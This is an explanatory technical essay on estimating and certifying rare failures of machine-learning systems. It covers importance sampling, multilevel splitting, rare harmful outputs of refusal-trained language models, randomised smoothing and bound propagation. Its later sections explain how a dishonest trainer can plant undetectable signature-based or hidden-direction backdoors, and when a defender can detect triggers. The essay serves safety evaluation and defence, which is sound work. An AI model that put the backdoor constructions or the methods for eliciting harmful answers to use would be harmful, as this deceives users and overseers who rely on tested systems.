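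These methods take little effort and work as long as people still believe the page is genuine, so a phisher, like a spammer, doesn't need to make the changes invisible. Intent is harder to establish here than in the Volkswagen case, because a blurred logo may be an attempt to evade the detector or just a poor copy, and the page alone is often not enough to tell which.

People can search patiently for a system's weaknesses even with simple tools. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans. In a query attack like those on image classifiers, he used 30 SIM cards to generate data and worked out the lender's rules. He then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

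A company cannot learn from either case how common subtle attacks are. The phishing study could include only pages the detector had picked up, and the lender learned of the fraud because the money was gone. An attacker who gets past a detector without causing an obvious loss may never appear in its records.

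## Estimating failures not yet seen, and proving that none exist

Records omit attacks that nobody noticed, and tests miss failures that are too rare to turn up. Testers can sometimes estimate the rate of a failure that ordinary testing has never produced, but the estimate applies only to inputs drawn from P. For some systems, a mathematician can prove that no failure exists within a defined set of inputs. The proof covers every input in that set, including any that an adversary picks.

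### Why random testing runs out

If a system fails on a share p of the inputs drawn from P, a tester needs about 1/p random tests on average to find one failure. Measuring p takes many more. After n tests, the relative standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(n × p), so getting it down to 10% takes about 100/p tests. For a failure rate of one in a billion, that is 10¹¹ tests, which would take about 317 years at ten tests per second. With far fewer than a billion tests, there will probably be no failures, and the rule of three then gives only an upper limit on p.

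### Importance sampling

In *importance sampling*, the tester draws inputs from a distribution Q that produces failures more often, then corrects for having done so. Let F(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. Then

p = E_P[F(x)] = E_Q[F(x) × P(x)/Q(x)].

Each failure counts as one divided by how many times more common it is under Q than under P, which is less than one. The equation is exact as long as Q can produce every failure that P can.

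The patterned system from the beginning fails when the first twenty bits of a random string are all 1, so its failure rate is 2⁻²⁰, or 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the tester instead makes each of those bits 1 with probability 0.9, about 12% of the strings cause a failure, and each failure has a weight of (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 7.8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying the fraction of failures by the weight again gives 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a thousand such strings, the tester can measure the rate to within about 8.5%. Ordinary testing would need 145 million strings for the same precision.

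The choice of Q can also make the estimate misleading. Suppose the system also fails on twenty leading zeros, which doubles its failure rate. Under Q, that pattern has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so in practice the sample will never include it. The estimate will be half the true rate, and repeated estimates will agree closely with one another. The method is still unbiased in theory, but only because one sample in 10²⁰ would include the pattern and have an enormous weight.

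### Multilevel splitting

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses a method that approaches the failure in stages. The method needs a score s(x) that measures how close the system is to failing and reaches zero when it fails. For an image classifier, s(x) could be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class.

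1. Draw N inputs from P and compute their scores.
2. Set a level that, say, the top tenth of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again.
4. Change each copy by many small random steps. A step may not take the score below the level, and the rule for accepting steps keeps the inputs distributed as P would distribute them above that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares that passed each level.

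The last step uses the identity

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁).

Estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ takes nine rounds if each round contributes a factor of one tenth. With 1,000 inputs and 100 steps per input in each round, this requires about 800,000 runs of the system. If the steps mix the inputs perfectly, the relative error is about 28%. Random testing would need about 12 billion runs for the same precision.

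If the system has no failures, the level never reaches zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report a failure rate of zero. This is a statistical finding, and it can be wrong if all the surviving inputs have gathered in one region while the failures lie in another. The method also depends on near-failures leading to failures. In the scrambled system, a cryptographic function scatters the exceptions, so no score improves as the search approaches one.

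Uesato replaced the score with a failure predictor that learned from weaker versions of an agent. All these methods need fewer tests because they use some knowledge of where failures lie.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods for estimating how often a random input makes a given token (a word or part of a word) a language model's top choice. They tested the methods on three very small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, and chose tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, which is usually too few for random testing to produce the chosen token even once.

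The two importance-sampling methods search for inputs that produce the target token. One uses gradients to adjust the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one input token at a time in a random walk towards higher scores for the target token, so it can also find combinations of input tokens that jointly produce it.

Instead of searching for such inputs, the other two methods record the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and extrapolate. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one splits each recorded signal into the part that matters most for the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 recordings into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. It assumes the part and the remainder are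 independent.

The table gives the average loss, which is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined signals | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
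| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the clearest advantage on the largest model. On a second measure, the random walk's typical error on that model was a factor of about five, compared with fourteen for the constant guess. The recombination method improved with many more samples, but only up to a point, so its assumption of independence was wrong often enough to limit its accuracy.

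These figures somewhat overstate how accurate the methods are. An estimate of zero would have an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true rates, which a tester would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero. Both importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they had found no input that produced them.

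Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal signals, which vary continuously and so can be changed in smaller steps than text can. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did better than recombination on two of the models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. An auditor checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer recombination for that reason, but an estimator that usually errs upwards still doesn't provide an upper limit.

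### One prompt, many answers

A deployed language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a fixed prompt can occasionally lead to a bad answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models that their developers had trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word, but when it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

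Another model judged the answers, and its errors matter at this scale. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the tested model always refused. The judge's false-alarm rate is probably lower, since only 17.9% of the requests had a flagged answer from Olmo-3-7B.

Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with fewer samples by altering a model's internal signals to make it less safe, drawing answers from the altered version and reweighting them. This matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, for rates down to about 10⁻⁴. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's weights, training it to produce the rare event while penalising distance from the original. They tested over 300 events, with rates as low as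 10⁻⁹, on models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

Most of these events were the appearance of a particular token in the answer. That has little to do with safety, but it let Yang and colleagues check their results. At every position in an ordinary answer, the model assigns that token a probability of coming next. The researchers added up these probabilities until the token first appeared and averaged the sums over many answers. They could then calculate the true rate accurately even if the token never appeared.

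For rates below 10⁻⁷, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. The estimates were still rough. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. Yang and colleagues report that the random-walk method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) never produced the event when the event's verified rate was below about 10⁻⁵. They also warn that their own running check on the weights can show no problem while the altered model misses whole groups of answers, as in the example with twenty zeros.

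It may be possible to avoid sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center, presents a method for calculating how a distribution of inputs changes as it passes through a simple type of neural network. The method needed much less computation than sampling, but only for wide networks with random weights. Training adds structure that the method may not capture.

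### Forecasting from a small evaluation

A developer may test a thousand prompts before release and then receive a billion from users. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use the test prompts to predict the worst of the prompts received after release. They measured each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is useful even when no answer in the test shows the behaviour.

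Their forecast rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. If q is a prompt's elicitation probability, they compute the score

ψ = −ln(−ln q).

For a broad family of distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above ψ eventually falls in a straight line as ψ rises. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extended to higher scores.

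Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the line implies that it will shrink by the same proportion with every further factor of ten. The top 0.01% should therefore reach 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and the top 0.001% 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts and found none with a probability above about one in 10,000 should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to succeed about once in sixty tries.

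Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models from 2024, using prompts that another model had written to extract dangerous chemical and biological information. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

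Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other wordings of the same information. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts. No test extrapolated more than about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation, and going from a thousand prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating six.

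The forecasts also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones. Jones and colleagues did not test them under a shift in the prompts or against an adversary who adapts to the model's replies. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts for new prompts with good results, but they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so different wordings of the same request probably ended up on both sides of the split.

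### What an estimated rate leaves open

The same rewordings show how much an estimate depends on P. For one request to the model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated a 5.0 × 10⁻¹² chance of a harmful answer, which is far too small to check by plain sampling. Another model wrote 25 paraphrases of the request, with no attempt to mislead, and the estimate for the worst of them was 1.5 × 10⁻³. Even if the other 24 were perfectly safe, the average over all 25 would be 6 × 10⁻⁵, about ten million times the estimate for the original wording.

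An adversary can do much more than paraphrase. A system that fails on one in a billion inputs from P will fail about once in three years if it receives a million ordinary inputs a day. But that rate doesn't limit how often it fails against an adversary who can follow a gradient or submit inputs that never occur under P.

The method a tester uses to estimate a failure rate can also help an attacker cause failures. In the twenty-bit example, importance sampling worked because the tester had found a distribution Q under which 12% of inputs fail, and an attacker can use the same Q. Wu and Hilton point out that any method of finding bad inputs can be used for importance sampling if the tester can compute the weights. Training a model to lower the resulting estimate then amounts to adversarial training. A low rate measured this way should reassure an operator about accidental failures, but it should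 also worry an operator whose system someone may want to attack.

Extrapolation may still work where the search is too hard. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function, turns any input into 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output. Wu and Hilton consider such estimates promising because they could reveal a danger that no search would find.

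They also describe how an estimate could cover adversarially chosen inputs. The tester would use a distribution that gives some probability to every input the system could receive. If the failure rate under that distribution were lower than the probability of the least likely input, no input could cause a failure. If the inputs were 100-bit strings, all equally likely, the rate would have to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. None of the methods above comes near that accuracy on a trained network, so a guarantee against every input in a set needs a different kind of argument.

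### Randomised smoothing

Ford and colleagues' formula linked errors on noisy inputs to the distance to the nearest error, but only for a flat decision boundary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) changed the classifier to turn this link into a guarantee that needs no assumption about the boundary. The *smoothed* classifier makes many copies of the image, adds bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ to each number in each copy, runs the original classifier on every copy, and returns the most common answer.

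Suppose the original classifier answers "panda" on at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies of an image, where p is above one half. An adversary moves the image by a distance D, which shifts all the noisy copies with it. The adversary succeeds if the classifier answers "panda" on less than half of the shifted copies.

We know nothing about where the other answers lie, so assume the worst. They make up at most 1 − p of the original cloud, and they do the most damage if they occupy the part that gains most from the move. That part is everything beyond a flat surface at right angles to the move, on the side the image is moving towards. The surface is at a distance of σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, "panda" keeps a share of

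Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ).

This is above one half as long as D is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is about 1.16. A move of length 1 could reduce the share of "panda" from 99% to 63% at worst, so the answer would still be "panda". Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be made larger without knowing more about the original classifier, because that classifier's boundary could be the flat surface in the argument.

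Athalye and colleagues defeated an earlier randomised defence with altered images that were misclassified under nearly every random draw. No such image exists for the smoothed classifier within the radius R. As with Miller-Rabin, the guarantee holds in practice only if the adversary cannot predict the tester's random draws.

### The number of noisy copies

Nobody can run a large network on all possible noisy copies, so the tester must estimate p from a sample. If the network gives the same answer for all n copies in the sample, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The rule of three uses the same reasoning with a lower confidence level. The table shows the largest radius that a sample of each size can support when σ is 0.5.

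| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Lower limit for p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to a million adds only about a third to the radius. A radius of 3 would take seven billion copies, all classified the same way. Doubling the noise to σ = 1 reduces this to about 5,100, but the classifier then has to recognise much noisier images. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet reflect this trade-off.

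| Noise σ | Correct on unaltered images | Radius | Correct, with a certificate for this radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### Bound propagation

Another way to certify a network is to calculate, layer by layer, the range each internal signal can take when the input varies within set limits. For example, a tiny network might have two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4. Its first layer computes a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output is a − b − 0.5, which is 0.3 here, and a positive output means "yes".

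If an adversary can change each input by up to 0.05, then a lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and b between 0.1 and 0.3. The output is at least 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, so a few additions prove that the answer is "yes" for all of the infinitely many inputs the adversary can choose.

If the adversary may change each input by up to 0.1, a can be as low as 0.8 and b as high as 0.4, which gives a lower limit of −0.1 and therefore no certificate. Yet the network has no exception in this range either, because the output equals 2 × x₂ − 0.5, which is never below 0.1. The calculated limit is too low because it combines the lowest a, which requires x₁ to be 0.5, with the highest b, which requires x₁ to be 0.7. More careful methods keep such connections between a and b as linear formulas, but they take more computation.

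These losses build up from layer to layer in a deep network, so certification often fails only because the bounds are too loose. Exact methods avoid this by checking the cases where each signal is or is not cut off at zero, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. At the time of Cohen and colleagues' paper, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 internal signals, and even the looser methods had not scaled to ImageNet.

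Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds, which makes proofs easier but usually lowers accuracy. A user choosing between the CIFAR-10 network with proofs and the leader of the robustness ranking, which has no proofs, has to decide whether certainty about a third of the test images matters more to them than good evidence about nearly three quarters.

### The certified set and the inputs that matter

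A certificate covers only the set of inputs it describes. Smoothing with Gaussian noise, for example, certifies a ball around an image, measured in Euclidean distance. Other shapes need other kinds of noise. Several papers have proved limits on what smoothing can achieve, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

The largest certified radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results is 3. Changing every pixel value in such an image by 4/255, the usual limit for attacks on ImageNet, moves the image by 6.1. Adding a white 20-by-20-pixel sticker to a black surface moves it by 34.6, so a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not protect against someone putting a sticker like this on the sign.

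A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If the smoothed classifier calls a panda a gibbon, there may be a proof that it will still do so after any small change to the image. The certified shares in the table include only correct answers, which can be identified because the test images have known labels. For a new photograph, the user knows the radius but not whether the answer is right.

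The gap is smaller when the inputs are a few physical quantities. Webb and colleagues describe a network that advises an unmanned aircraft how to steer to avoid another aircraft. Its inputs include the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and engineers have specified ten properties its advice should have when the inputs fall within given ranges. A proof of one of these properties covers situations that matter to a pilot. For image classifiers, no one has a comparable description of, for example, every photograph that contains a stop sign.

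### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if the person who trained a network is dishonest, it can be impossible to find the network's exceptions by inspection, even with access to all its weights. A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone who knows a secret change the network's answer.

The first construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A dishonest trainer adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. If certain fine details of the input form a valid signature of the rest, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before.

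A 512-bit signature would fit in the lowest bits of 512 of the numbers in an image. Writing it there changes each number by at most one brightness level and moves the image by less than 0.09. The trainer can therefore change the classifier's answer for any image by altering the image invisibly. Everyone else could test the classifier for years without finding a valid signature. The classifier would do exactly as well as the original under random testing, multilevel splitting and gradient attacks.

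The theorem states that no efficient procedure limited to querying the two classifiers can tell them apart, except with negligible probability. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most internet security also assumes. An inspector who could read the backdoored classifier might notice the signature check, so Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that full inspection would not reveal.

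That construction applies to training methods that begin by drawing a large set of random features. An honest trainer draws the random numbers from a bell curve, while a dishonest one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden pattern along a secret direction. The dishonest trainer can later change the classifier's answer by moving an input along that direction. Even an inspector who sees the weights and the training data may be unable to detect the pattern. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to those behind some modern encryption, is hard to solve.

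Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can find backdoors in every classifier. This does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable, and their result for backdoors that stay hidden even when the whole model can be inspected covers only particular training methods. The theorem also gives no reason to think that ordinary training would produce such backdoors by accident. In ordinarily trained image classifiers, the inputs on which an observed correlation fails are easy to find, which is why adversarial testing works on these classifiers.

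The theorem also does not rule out making a backdoor useless without detecting it. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee assumes nothing about the original classifier, so it holds even for one built by a dishonest trainer. Noise with σ = 0.25 would scramble the lowest bits of every number in the input and destroy the signature. No secret would let the trainer change the smoothed answer within the certified radius. A trainer who expected this defense could design a backdoor that needs a larger change to the input. If the dishonest trainer controls only the random numbers, drawing them in public would also prevent the attack.

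### When a defender can recognise the trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can win the following game. An ordinary input is chosen at random as the *trigger*. The attacker then has to change a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives a function and an input, and has to judge whether the input is the trigger of a backdoor.

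The defender has a chance because the trigger is chosen at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger might pick an unusual part of the input space where a strange answer looks natural, but inserting a backdoor at a random point may require changing the function in a way the defender can detect.

A decision tree, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input and gives the answer at the end of the branch the input follows. To change the answer on one random input and almost nowhere else, the attacker usually has to add a long branch that almost no other inputs follow. The defender can distrust any input that ends up on such a branch, without learning the correct function.

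Christiano and colleagues found that, with unlimited computing power, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it from examples. With realistic limits on computation, defence can be easier than learning, as it is for decision trees. But defence becomes impossible when the functions are rich enough to support *obfuscation*, rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can tell how it works. An attacker can then hide the check for the trigger inside the program.

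Large neural networks can in principle represent such obfuscated programs, so no defence will work on every possible network. A network from ordinary training may be much more like the decision tree, with rare behaviour that leaves visible traces in its internal signals. Neither theorem establishes which description fits a given network, which depends partly on whether its trainer had a reason to hide something.
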